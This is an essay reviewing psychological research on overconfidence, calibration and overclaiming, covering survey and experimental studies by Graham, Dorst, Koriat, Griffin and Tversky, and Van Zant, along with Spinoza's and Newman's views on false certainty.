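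Later work suggests that question selection is only part of the explanation. Sieck (2007) cites experiments by Griffin and Tversky in which overconfidence remained after correcting for question selection, and Harvey (1997) reached the same conclusion in a review. In the published version of his paper, Dorst reports drawing random pairs from the 20 largest US cities and asking 200 US residents which city in each pair had more people. Their average confidence was 79.8%, but only 68.0% of their answers were right.

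Selecting questions at random does not guarantee that errors will be independent. Someone who overestimates the population of Seattle may get several questions comparing it with other cities wrong for the same reason. Dozens of questions about one subject can therefore behave somewhat like a smaller number of independent questions.

### Random error in reports

Careless reporting can distort a calibration curve even if the questions are fair and every judgement is sound. Suppose someone answers 300 questions and is 0.6 confident in 100 of the answers, 0.8 confident in another 100 and 1.0 confident in the rest. This person is perfectly calibrated, so the three groups contain 60, 80 and 100 right answers. But a quarter of the reported confidences are one step too high and a quarter are one step too low, except where that step would fall outside the scale, which runs from 0.6 to 1.0.

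| Reported confidence | Confidence actually held | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75 at 0.6, 25 at 0.8 | 65 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 25 at 0.6, 50 at 0.8, 25 at 1.0 | 80 of 100 |
| 1.0 | 25 at 0.8, 75 at 1.0 | 95 of 100 |

The person looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. At the top, the confidence they report is on average 0.05 higher than the confidence they hold, so they overclaim by accident.

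Sorting the same answers by how sure the person was, rather than by the confidence they reported, reverses the impression. The 100 answers the person was sure of were all true, but the average report for them was only 0.95, which looks like underconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to reconcile two seemingly contradictory bodies of research. Researchers who sorted judgements by objective probability had generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted by stated confidence had found them too sure.

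Harvey objects that people who offer this explanation use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. In the example, the errors tilt the curve but create no overall gap, because average reported confidence is 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right. On a hard test, errors can create a gap. If the person had been 0.6 confident in all 300 answers, errors could only have raised the reports, and the average report would have been 0.65 with 60% of the answers right. Dorst cites statistical tests by Budescu and colleagues suggesting that errors in reporting are too small to explain all the miscalibration that psychologists observe.

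Random error can also arise before a person reports their confidence, while they are deciding how confident to be. In that case they really are overconfident about many of the answers they rate at the top of the scale, but they have no general tendency to be overconfident.

### Hard and easy questions

People tend to look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Dorst found this effect in his study of American cities when he divided the questions by whether more or less than 75% of the answers were right. Language models show a similar pattern.

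| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Sorting questions by how people did on them automatically produces some of the overconfidence seen on hard questions and the underconfidence seen on easy ones. In the extreme case, where answers are sorted into right and wrong, even a perfectly rational person will be too confident about the wrong answers and not confident enough about the right ones. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than commonly assumed that people don't adjust their confidence enough for the difficulty of the task.

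The effect can also appear when researchers compare whole tests. Dorst simulated a guesser who bets on coins that are 50% to 100% likely to land as she predicts, and who always knows each coin's exact bias. She was perfectly calibrated across all the simulated tests, but her average confidence was 72.7% on tests where 60% of her guesses were right, and 77% on tests where 90% were right. Her confidence falls when the coins are less predictable, but low scores are also partly due to bad luck, which she can't foresee. In this model, we should therefore expect even a perfect reasoner's average confidence to exceed her accuracy by 12.7 points on tests where she scores 60%.

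The 200 people in the city study did worse than this perfect reasoner. Their confidence matched the simulation better when Dorst added large random errors to the guesser's judgement, but scores as low as theirs were still extremely rare. People got 45.2% of the hard questions right, while only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer right answers. Dorst then used a model in which the evidence about a whole subject can be misleading. This model produced such low scores more often and fitted the data well.

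He had built this model beforehand but thought of applying it only after seeing the results, and he tells readers to treat the fit with caution. That caution is justified because a model that can adjust both the size of the errors and how misleading the evidence is could also fit answers from people who reason badly. The simulations show that much of the hard–easy effect could occur without irrational bias, but not how much of it does.

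### Replies to the sceptics

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated" (quoted in Dorst). Gigerenzer had complained that psychologists simply assumed there were norms for judging the probability of a single event. Vranas (2000) answers that such probabilities make sense and that the laws of probability apply to them.

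Vranas's point does not imply that rational people will be calibrated on every test. A person who says "60 percent" for each toss in the urn example obeys the laws of probability but is bound to be miscalibrated. Kahneman and Tversky's demand is more reasonable for a long record on many unrelated subjects, where the effects of misleading evidence are more likely to cancel out.

Estimates of quantities may be weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value as little as half the time. They argue that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to allow for it when they spread probability over the possible values.

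Dorst replies that this could happen to rational people too. Someone who gives a 90% range is typically 95% sure the value is above the lower end and 95% sure it is below the upper end. His simulations suggest that on hard tests no more than 75% of these beliefs will be true. If each end is wrong 25% of the time, the range will miss 50% of the time, because the value can't be beyond both ends at once. This reply works less well for Moore and Healy's students, because their ranges were too narrow even on the medium quizzes, where the average score was close to what they had expected.

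People may also misunderstand what researchers mean by a 90% range. In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst and Mandelkern discuss people who gave ten such ranges and then estimated that only about six contained the right answer. Perhaps these people were only about 60% confident in each range they labelled "90 percent". If so, much of the gap between 90% and the share of ranges that contained the right answer would come from overclaiming or misunderstanding. But they may have judged the total differently from the individual ranges, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would predict.

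Experimenters can avoid the problem by inferring confidence from behaviour. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore had people estimate the local high temperature on randomly selected days. In some rounds, participants won lottery tickets for correct guesses and overestimates but not for underestimates, so they did best by guessing higher than they thought. The less sure they were, the more they should have raised their guesses. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that they raised their guesses, but not enough given how inaccurate they were. This tendency disappeared only when the researchers exaggerated participants' errors by a factor of 2.5.

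This is better evidence of overconfidence than a trivia quiz. The participants never had to state a probability and gained nothing by sounding sure. The days were a random sample, so nobody had picked them for their surprising weather, and feedback gave the participants evidence about the size of their errors. *Overconfidence in an Objective Anticipatory Motor Task* describes a similar result for physical skill. People had to press a key at the same moment as a predictable visual event, and were sometimes penalized for being too early or too late. They would have won the most by allowing for their own timing errors, but they underestimated the size of those errors.

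### Bridge players and feedback

In the card game bridge, two partners bid for a contract, which commits them to winning a certain number of rounds. In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Keren (1987) asked players how likely the contract was to succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Feedback may explain why bridge players are well calibrated. They judge their chances on every hand and learn the result a few minutes later. Weather forecasters also get prompt feedback, and those with years of practice at giving probabilities are quite well calibrated. Bridge is also a fair test of calibration, because shuffling prevents anyone from choosing hands that would mislead the players.

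But amateurs see the results of their hands too, so feedback alone may not be enough. Experts have usually played many more hands, and people with poor judgement may never become experts. Still, in an experiment by Arkes and colleagues that Sieck describes, people who learned how they had done on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test were less overconfident afterwards, presumably because they expected more tricky questions. Moore and Healy's students saw their results after every quiz but did not steadily improve at estimating their scores over 18 rounds. The quizzes varied in difficulty, so a student who learned that one was hard could not assume that the next would be.

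### What a sound test needs

A researcher who wants to find out whether people are overconfident should choose questions at random from a defined subject, and preferably from several, so that one widely shared mistake cannot determine the result. The main analysis should also pool the hard and easy questions. In Dorst's study, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 points on the hard questions but only 12 overall.

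Researchers need to compare the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy with the gap a rational answerer would have on the same test. Dorst proposes simulating that answerer with a model of how the researcher chose the questions and how correlated errors are likely to be. Settling on the model before anyone sees the answers would prevent researchers from picking one to make the participants look rational or overconfident.

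Researchers can also supply the evidence themselves. For example, they can tell people what an urn might contain, show them draws from it, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the warranted confidence. This removes most of the guesswork about the benchmark, but people may reason differently about urns than about cities or their own abilities. Researchers who compared people's judgements with objective probabilities in this way generally found the judgements too cautious, though Erev and colleagues' argument about random error applies to those results as well.

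Asking the same questions twice can show how much of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from random error. If the careless reporter in the earlier example answered the questions again after forgetting the first reports, the answers first reported at 1.0 would average only 0.91 the second time. Since 95% of them were right, the apparent overconfidence would disappear. A person who really was certain of those answers and reported accurately would say 1.0 again.

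Repeating the measurement on different tasks shows whether overconfidence is a lasting trait. Li (2024) compared people's performance at forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and followed up ten months later. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. Overprecision may have been, depending on how Li measured it.

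## Whether people who claim certainty about falsehoods are certain

A calibration record does not show whether someone who said "I'm certain" about a falsehood was completely convinced of it (false certainty) or was claiming more confidence than they had (overclaiming). One view is that people often claim certainty about falsehoods but are seldom certain of them, so overclaiming is much more common than false certainty.

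This could mean that most false claims of certainty are overclaims. It could also mean that people overclaim more often than they are certain of falsehoods, which is more easily true because people can also overclaim about truths. Someone who half-remembers that absinthe is a liqueur and says "I'm certain it is" has overclaimed but is right.

### Spinoza and Newman on false certainty

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza held that nobody is certain of anything false. In his *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that a man content with a false idea merely does not doubt it, because nothing has made his imagination waver. Spinoza thought certainty was something positive, not just the absence of doubt. He gave the example of a child who pictures a winged horse and has no other idea that rules it out. The child cannot doubt that the horse exists, but is not certain of it either.

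John Henry Newman also made truth part of the definition. In *Certitude*, chapter 7 of the *Grammar of Assent*, he defined certitude as a right conviction together with a consciousness of being right. He thought that most people have no clear idea of what they know, presume, suppose and "only assert", and that they call all of it certitude at various times. So when they change their minds, they seem to have lost a certainty they never had.

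Newman's example is a Protestant who says he is certain of Protestantism. This commits him to many separate propositions, which he holds in different ways. He is only of the opinion that St John wrote the Apocalypse, and he takes it on trust that there were seventy-two generations between Adam and Christ. He may be certain only that Christ is God, a doctrine he shares with Catholics. Newman partly blamed such claims of certainty on newspapers, which brought people news from around the world every morning and pressed them to take sides on many matters they had little right to speak about.

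If certainty requires truth, then by definition everyone who claims to be certain of a falsehood is mistaken about their own state, and no experiment could show otherwise. Spinoza refused to call a man certain of a falsehood even if nobody could make him doubt it. But that man is psychologically certain, since he is completely convinced, and refusing to call him certain does not reduce the number of people who are completely convinced and wrong.

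Newman saw this problem and declined to rely on his definition, in case anyone accused him of quibbling. Instead, he asked which people change their minds. He argued that the Jews who became Christians were mostly people already looking beyond the old law, not zealots for it, and he attributed St Paul's conversion to a miracle. His argument can be tested, at least in principle, by measuring how convinced people are before some of them change their minds. But Newman also proposed a rule that whoever loses a conviction is "thereby proved not to have been certain of it". Under that rule nobody could observe the loss of a certainty, so the claim that certainties last would again be true by definition.

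Newman admitted that what he called false certitudes occur. In one example, he is walking in the moonlight and sees a figure among the trees. He comes closer until all his doubt is gone, then reaches out and finds only a shadow. In another, a witness swears in court that the prisoner robbed him, and has to retract when the real robber appears. In both cases, someone is psychologically certain of a falsehood. Newman compared the sense of certitude to the bell of a clock. If the bell strikes at the wrong time, the clock needs regulating, but he saw no reason to do without clocks.

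Jay Newman (1978) argues in *Cardinal Newman on the Indefectibility of Certitude* that Cardinal Newman was inconsistent. Cardinal Newman held that a faculty he called the illative sense is the "sole and final" judge of when many probabilities add up to certainty about a practical matter. If so, our right to be certain depends on how reliable that faculty is. But in answering sceptics, he treated its past mistakes as just one consideration that good reasons can outweigh. The illative sense would itself have to judge whether those reasons are good enough. Jay Newman adds that nobody trusts a clock that has misled them until someone has repaired it, and that it is unclear who could repair an illative sense.

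Feedback on their judgements seems to help some forecasters, which partly answers that last question. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it concerns when people have a right to be certain. It does not affect the part of Cardinal Newman's view that researchers can test, which is his observation that people use one word for several states of mind.

### Asking the same people twice

Someone who is completely convinced of a fact should normally still be convinced a few weeks later, unless they have learned something new. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, used this idea to test claims of certainty. He surveyed Americans online in five studies between 2018 and 2021, then asked them the same questions again about a week to a year later. Between 420 and 1,983 people returned for each follow-up.

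In four of the studies, people chose between two answers and said how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. People who had been 100% certain of an answer later gave it an average probability of about 95% if it was correct and about 75% if it was wrong.

The table shows some of the results, including figures from Graham's *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?* (2022). Each figure is the average probability that people later gave to an answer they had first called 100% certain.

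| Question | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds certain offices, and which party controls the House | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Whether Barack Obama ever released his birth certificate | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Whether Donald Trump was recorded describing groping women | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Politically disputed facts about science and COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Some of the groups are small. Only 30 people in the follow-up had been certain that Obama never released his birth certificate, and only eight had been certain of a wrong answer about offices and parties.

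The remaining study used a different scale. People had to say whether the US government spends least on foreign aid, Medicare, defence or Social Security. Among people who reported the highest level of certainty, 80% of those who correctly chose foreign aid chose it again one to three weeks later, but only 43% of those who chose a wrong answer repeated it. Random choice would have produced 25%.

Political misinformation does not seem to explain the pattern. Certainty that vaccines cause autism was no more stable than certainty that electrons are larger than atoms, a mistake that no politician encourages. The exception was the false claim that the Trump administration had secured cuts to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the pandemic. People who were certain of this claim later gave it an average probability of 0.86, and Graham accepts that a reasonable reader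 could call that a firmly held false belief.

### Miseducated guesses

Graham calls many of the wrong answers "miseducated guesses". Someone making a miseducated guess, unlike a blind guesser, remembers something relevant, but it points to the wrong answer and doesn't settle the question. They may briefly feel sure if everything that comes to mind happens to point the same way, but on another day they may remember something else.

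One Republican was 87% sure that Obama had never released his birth certificate. They did not recall seeing one, and reasoned that if it existed, it would have settled where Obama was born. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it.

Instruction should help if part of the problem is that people don't know how to turn such reasoning into a number. Graham gave half of the people in the two science studies a short training exercise before they answered. They read about four imaginary people answering a question about the price of petrol, and judged how sure each should be. One lived in a city, had no car and had no idea of the price, so the right answer was 50%. Another knew local prices but not those elsewhere, so the right answer was 70%. After each case, they read the best answer and the reason for it. Most finished in little more than a minute.

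The correlation between the first and second measurements of false beliefs was 0.149 without training and 0.205 with it, an improvement of nearly 40%, which suggests that some of the instability comes from how people use the scale. But 0.205 is still weak, so most of the instability remained. The training lowered average certainty by only about one percentage point and mostly changed which answers people were sure of.

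### Wrong answers that nobody called certain

Many people who give wrong answers don't claim to be certain of them. Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015), in *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?*, examined what Americans believed about President Obama's health care law. They counted a wrong answer as a misperception only if the person was confident in it. Misperceptions were far less common than wrong answers, and were most common on points where political leaders had prominently and persistently made false claims.

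*Americans' Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*, a related report by a team that included the same three researchers, shows how they measured confidence. Gross, Stark and colleagues surveyed 1,271 adults in 2010 and 1,334 in 2012. They described 18 provisions, of which 12 were in the law and six, such as panels of officials deciding who gets treatment, were not. After each answer they asked, "How sure are you about this?" and counted only "very sure" and "extremely sure" as certain. They preferred this to offering a "don't know" option because some people choose "don't know" despite having a belief, while others give an answer with hardly any confidence.

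Taking confidence into account also reduced the number of people who seemed to know the truth. In 2012, 80% of people correctly said that the law let parents keep children on their insurance, but only 52% did so with high certainty, according to KFF Health News' *Those Who Like The Health Law And Those Who Understand*. For every other provision, fewer than 40% were both correct and highly certain.

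These surveys support the claim that certainty about falsehoods is much rarer than false answers, but they do not show that people overclaim. Someone who gives a wrong answer and then says "slightly sure" has reported their doubt as soon as anyone asked. Whether their original answer was an overclaim depends on what an unqualified survey answer conveys, and in a quiz it may convey only a best guess.

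### Answers that people do not believe

*A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2023) describes "partisan cheerleading", in which people choose the answer that suits their party even though they know it is wrong. A cheerleader's credence in the chosen answer is below 0.5, so a cheerleader who claims to be certain of it overstates their confidence by more than 0.5.

It is hard to tell how often people claim certainty about falsehoods without being certain. Shen and colleagues assigned 1,253 people to four versions of nine political questions. When the questions mentioned that some people believed the falsehood and did not offer "don't know", people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the truth suited their party. The gap was 21 points when the researchers removed the mention of other people's beliefs, discouraged guessing and offered "don't know". Counting a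 right answer as knowledge only if people were confident in it reduced party gaps by up to half.

But discouraging guesses can narrow the gap by removing sincere answers as well as cheerleading. A Republican who does not know what happened to the budget deficit under Obama may guess that it rose because he expects Democrats to spend too much. His guess is biased, but he believes it to some extent.

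Graham tested for insincerity more directly by offering prizes. At the end of one survey, people entered draws for up to $100 and chose between winning if their answer was right and taking a fixed chance of winning, such as 8 in 10. Anyone who overstated their confidence to support their party would lower their chance of winning. Someone who prefers relying on their answer to an 8 in 10 chance, but prefers a 9 in 10 chance to relying on their answer, has a credence between 0.8 and 0.9.

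People who had just claimed 100% certainty about a falsehood that suited their party revealed an average credence of 0.78. The figure for wrong answers to ordinary political knowledge questions was 0.81, not significantly different. Partisan cheerleading therefore does not seem to be the main reason people claim more certainty about falsehoods than they have. Graham found more signs of it with convenient truths, where people seemed to exaggerate their certainty more than they did with convenient falsehoods.

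There is also evidence that claims of certainty are at least partly sincere. Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025), in *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, modelled how Americans' beliefs about the health care law related to whether they liked it. Beliefs that people called certain were more strongly related to their attitudes, whether the beliefs were true or false. If claims of certainty about falsehoods were only noise, they should not predict attitudes in this way. However, disliking a law may also make people surer of bad things they hear about it, so attitudes could be influencing certainty instead.

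### Evidence that people mean it

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977). People answered general-knowledge questions in several formats and stated the probability that each answer was right. Answers they called certain were wrong about 17% to 30% of the time, depending on the format. In three further experiments, people stated odds instead. When they gave odds of 100:1, they were right only 73% to 80% of the time, rather than the roughly 99% those odds imply.

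To find out whether people believed their own odds, the researchers offered some of them a gamble on every answer to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. Participants would pay a dollar if the answer was wrong. Whether it was right or wrong, the experimenter would also draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and would pay the participant a dollar if the chip was red. The game is fair to someone whose 50:1 answers are right 50 times out of 51. Someone who is right only three times out of four loses an average of 25 cents per answer and wins back about two cents. Most people who received the offer agreed to play.

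Agreeing to such a bet suggests that the odds people gave were close to what they believed, which would mean they were overconfident rather than overclaiming. But the game was never played for money, so nobody lost anything by agreeing. A participant might also have been willing to bet on a whole set of answers while doubting some of them.

The questions may have been unusually misleading, as in other calibration studies. That would affect how often people were wrong, but not whether they were certain. Someone completely convinced of a wrong answer by a trick question is still certain of a falsehood.

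Answers that were both certain and wrong were less common than a reader might assume from the high error rates. When people supplied their own answers, they claimed certainty for 19.7% of them, and 16.9% of those certain answers were wrong. That is 0.197 × 0.169, or about 3%, of all answers.

The counts in Graham's appendix give a similar figure. In the 2019 and 2020 surveys, people who favoured one of the main parties gave 3,065 answers to politically disputed questions. They were 100% certain of 973 answers, of which 111 were wrong (11% of the certain answers and 3.6% of all answers). The share of certain answers that were wrong varied greatly with the subject. It was 42 of 901 on ordinary political knowledge. In the 2020 survey, it was 50 of 129 when the falsehood suited the person's party.

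### Two sets of results, several explanations

The figures from 1977 are compatible with Graham's, although the first seem to show that people are often certain of falsehoods and the second seem to show that they are not. Suppose 600 people each say they are 100% certain of an answer. 500 are completely convinced, and the other 100 are guessing but say "100%" through carelessness or bravado.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
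|---|---|---|---|
| Completely convinced | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All who say "100% certain" | 500 | 100 | 600 |

About 17% of these claims of certainty are wrong, which is at the low end of the range that Fischhoff and colleagues found. Suppose everyone answers again a month later, and the convinced people still say 100% while the guessers give their first answer an average probability of 0.5. The average is then (450 + 25)/500, or 0.95, for the right answers and (50 + 25)/100, or 0.75, for the wrong ones. These are the averages that Graham reports.

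In this invented group, half of the false claims of certainty are overclaims and half are false certainties, so overclaims are not the majority. But half of the guessers happened to be right, and counting them brings the total to 100 overclaims, compared with 50 false certainties. The example also shows why wrong claims of certainty are less stable than right ones. Guessers are wrong more often than convinced people, so they make up a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

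Other groups would produce the same averages. If everyone who was right had a credence of 0.95 and everyone who was wrong had a credence of 0.75, then everyone overclaimed and nobody was certain of a falsehood. If instead all 600 were completely convinced at first and some later began to doubt, then nobody overclaimed and there were 100 false certainties.

Graham concludes that even the typical person who claims certainty about a falsehood is not deeply convinced of it. An average of 0.75 does not establish this, because it could come from a mixture of firm believers and guessers. But since the highest possible answer is 1, it does mean that at most 75% of these people were still completely certain at the follow-up. On the birth certificate question, where the average was 0.45, most were no longer completely certain.

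They may still have been certain the first time. Graham treats a person's true belief as the average of what they would say on many occasions, and unstable answers show that this average is lower than the first answer suggested. But held confidence is the confidence someone has at the time. A person who is completely convinced on Monday and has doubts on Tuesday was overconfident on Monday, but did not overclaim. The man in the moonlight was sure that he saw a man until he put out his arm, and he would not have been lying or exaggerating if he had said before then that he was certain.

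The prize draws reduce this problem because people chose between prizes in the same survey as they made their claims, with little time to change their minds. Among those who had claimed certainty about falsehoods, the choices still implied average confidence levels of only about 0.8. This is the best evidence here that some of them were overclaiming. However, choosing between prizes may itself have made people reconsider. The method also seems to understate confidence a little, since people who were certain of correct answers about politics averaged 0.95.

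The evidence therefore suggests but does not prove that overclaiming is widespread. Some people who claim certainty about falsehoods have doubts, and this is more common among them than among people who claim certainty about truths, but we don't know whether most of them have doubts. The answer also depends on how strictly one defines certainty. If it requires a credence of exactly 1, someone who is 99.9% sure and says "I'm certain" has overclaimed, and overclaims may well outnumber cases of actual certainty about falsehoods for that trivial reason.

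### How to count overclaims directly

To count overclaiming directly, researchers would need to measure how confident people are in each claim as soon as they make it. They could let people answer questions in their own words and note when they say they are certain. They could then immediately offer a choice between a prize if the answer is right and a 99% chance of the same prize. Someone who is completely convinced should rely on their answer, while someone less than 99% confident should take the 99% chance. Researchers would set this cutoff in advance and count anyone below it as overclaiming.

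Some people will choose carelessly. To estimate how many, the researchers could include questions whose answers nobody could seriously doubt, such as the participant's first name, and see how often people still take the 99% chance. They could also repeat the offer a day and a month later. A person who relies on the answer at first but not a month later was only temporarily certain, while one who takes the 99% chance straight away was probably never certain.

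The researchers would have to report how many people made each choice, because the average could be the same for a mixture of believers and guessers as for a group who all have moderate doubts. They would also need many answers. If about 3% are both certain and wrong, collecting 1,000 such cases would take roughly 30,000.

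## Why people claim more than they believe or know

Some causes of overstatement make people too confident, while others make them claim more confidence than they have, so the remedies differ. A mechanic who has misjudged the evidence needs a better way to weigh it, but one who exaggerates to win customers needs a reason to stop.

### Looking for reasons in favour

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected in *Reasons for Confidence* that people become overconfident because they look mainly for reasons that support the answer they already prefer. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person answered ten questions in the usual way. For ten more of similar difficulty, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option, and rated each reason's strength.

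Without the lists, the 68 people in the analysis averaged 72.0% confidence and got 62.9% of the answers right, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. With the lists, confidence fell to 69.7% and accuracy rose to 66.9%, so the gap shrank to 2.8 points. The rise in accuracy accounted for more of the improvement than the drop in confidence, but it was not statistically significant by itself.

Judging from the ratings, people seem to neglect reasons that count against their chosen answer. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for that answer (a correlation of 0.66), but it had almost no connection with the strength of the reasons against it or for the other answer.

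In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason for their answer made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing a reason against it narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 points to 5.2, which was not a significant change, but the calibration error in the Brier score fell significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one reason of each kind had no significant effect. Many people found it hard to argue against themselves, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the "against" group from the main analysis because they had written mostly supporting reasons.

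Misleading questions cannot easily explain these improvements, because people answered similar questions with and without giving reasons. They also got no feedback, so they had not simply learned to state lower numbers. Koriat and colleagues conclude that overconfidence comes partly from how people weigh evidence, not just from how they turn a feeling into a number. Asking for objections may also hint that the experimenter expects less confidence, which would lower the confidence people report without changing what they believe. Either way, a single objection helps only a little, and the larger benefit in the first experiment took about three minutes per question.

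### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

People may also misjudge the evidence they do consider. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes experiments he ran with Dale Griffin. They proposed that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, or how strikingly it points one way, and too little to its weight, Keynes's term for the amount of evidence.

Students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They read the results of various numbers of spins and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads. Each head cancels out a tail, so only the difference between their numbers matters. Every sample in the table has five more heads than tails, so the odds that the coin favours heads are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6:1, and the warranted confidence is 88%.

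| Heads | Tails | Warranted confidence | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students seem to have judged by the proportion of heads, which falls from 100% in the first sample to 58% in the last. They also gave too little weight to what they knew beforehand. When a coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads before the spins, seven heads in ten should have raised their confidence to 36%, but the median answer was 60%.

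Griffin and Tversky thought the same habit explains much of the overconfidence in daily life, where people form strong impressions from little evidence. In one of their studies, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted how they and the stranger would each play a game in which players could cooperate or exploit each other. The students were about equally confident in their predictions for the stranger (83%) and for themselves (84%), but they were right only 68% of the time about the stranger and 81% of the time about themselves.

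Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the coin study with dice and real money. They rolled the dice in front of 111 people and inferred each person's credences from their bets. After adjusting for people's dislike of risk, credences after striking samples and after plentiful ones differed by 6.1 points on average when they should have been equal, compared with 20.6 points in the original study. Even after the most striking samples, people were less confident than they should have been.

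People therefore seem to give too little weight to the amount of evidence, but these experiments only weakly support the claim that striking evidence makes them overconfident. Even in the original coin study, the students were at most 4.5 points too confident in the samples shown above, and as much as 28 points too cautious. The predictions about strangers support the theory better, perhaps because people can easily count dice but struggle to judge how much they have learned from a five-minute conversation.

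### Rewards for sounding sure

Someone who judges the evidence correctly can still gain by exaggerating. Many studies have found that jurors are more likely to believe a witness who seems confident (Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). In experiments by Radzevick and Moore (2011, *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*), advisers tried to sell their advice, and their overconfidence helped them find buyers. They expressed even more overconfidence when they had to compete with other advisers for customers, including when some advisers were better than others.

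If advisers overstate their confidence because buyers reward it, they should become more careful when buyers start to punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people who predicted whether each of ten stocks, shown in turn, would end up above a certain price. Some made their predictions privately. The others were advisers, who told a partner how confident they were and earned a raffle ticket each time the partner paid to see their prediction.

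The partner was really a program based on the choices of earlier participants. In the first round, it rewarded confidence. After that, each percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the adviser's odds of being hired in the next round by 5%, while confidence in a right prediction made no difference. Advisers who stated moderate confidence did best.

Advisers still stated more confidence than people who predicted privately, even in the tenth round. Private predictors became slightly less confident after a mistake and advisers did not, but the difference between the two reactions was not quite significant. Van Zant thinks sounding confident is such a habit for advisers that they don't notice when it hurts them. But they had little chance to learn this in ten rounds, because the program's choices were partly random. Only 16 advisers saw a very strong link between overconfidence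 and rejection, too few to show whether a clearer penalty would have worked.

Advisers exaggerated their confidence by only about three percentage points on average. All participants together were 81% confident and 53% accurate, so most of the overstatement occurred even without an audience.

Two further experiments show that the advisers' extra confidence was overclaiming rather than overconfidence. They stated their confidence twice, first as advisers and then privately, with a reward for honesty in the private answer. They claimed more publicly than privately when the message was about their own ability ("There is a __% chance that I can accurately tell you…"), but not significantly more when it was about the stock ("There is a __% chance that the stock's value will be…"). They also stopped exaggerating when they no longer gained from being hired. If the wish to impress had changed what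 they believed, their private answers should have risen too, but those did not change significantly. Another study, which asked for the private answer first and removed the reward for honesty, also found more confidence in public than in private.

Some professionals admit to overstating their confidence. Van Zant asked 94 people who give advice for a living about two occasions when they had been unsure. When convincing the other person of their expertise would help their business or career, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it would not.

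### When listeners can check

Sounding certain can make a speaker less credible if listeners discover a mistake. Jarrett describes an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which 48 students read a courtroom transcript. The students judged a witness more credible when she was absolutely sure of her testimony than when she admitted being uncertain. But when the witness turned out to have given the wrong time for a thief's departure, they judged the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

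In a second study, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the cautious one more. The mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were using a checkable claim to judge the witnesses' accounts of the accident, which they could not check.

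These results are consistent with the market experiments, because confidence can win trust until someone finds an error. Suppose a mechanic says "I'm certain" instead of giving honest odds, and gains one customer each time nobody catches him in a mistake but loses three each time somebody does. Exaggerating gains him customers on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one in four. If he is wrong 30% of the time, owners would have to check more than 83% of his diagnoses for honesty to be the better policy. If he is wrong half the time, they would have to check more than half.

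Owners usually find out within a day whether a battery performs as claimed. Someone who takes financial advice may wait years, and even then may not know whether the adviser was overconfident or unlucky. Van Zant points out that this delay also prevents advisers from learning that exaggeration loses them clients. Listeners who keep a record of what advisers said and what happened have a better chance of telling overconfidence from bad luck. They can also ask "How likely is the price to rise?" instead of "How confident are you in your prediction?", because advisers exaggerated less when the wording did not draw attention to their competence.

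### Being informative and being right

A speaker may risk being wrong in order to help. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in the 1990s that people want estimates to be both informative and accurate, and that these aims conflict. Liam faced the same conflict when he said that John would bring Indian food, which was more informative than saying "something to eat" but more likely to be wrong.

In *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, Cevolani and Coraci (2025) discuss one of Yaniv and Foster's examples. Participants learned that the US government spent $22.5 billion on education in 1987, then chose the better of two estimates, "18 to 20 billion" and "20 to 40 billion". About 80% preferred the first, although only the second contains the true figure.

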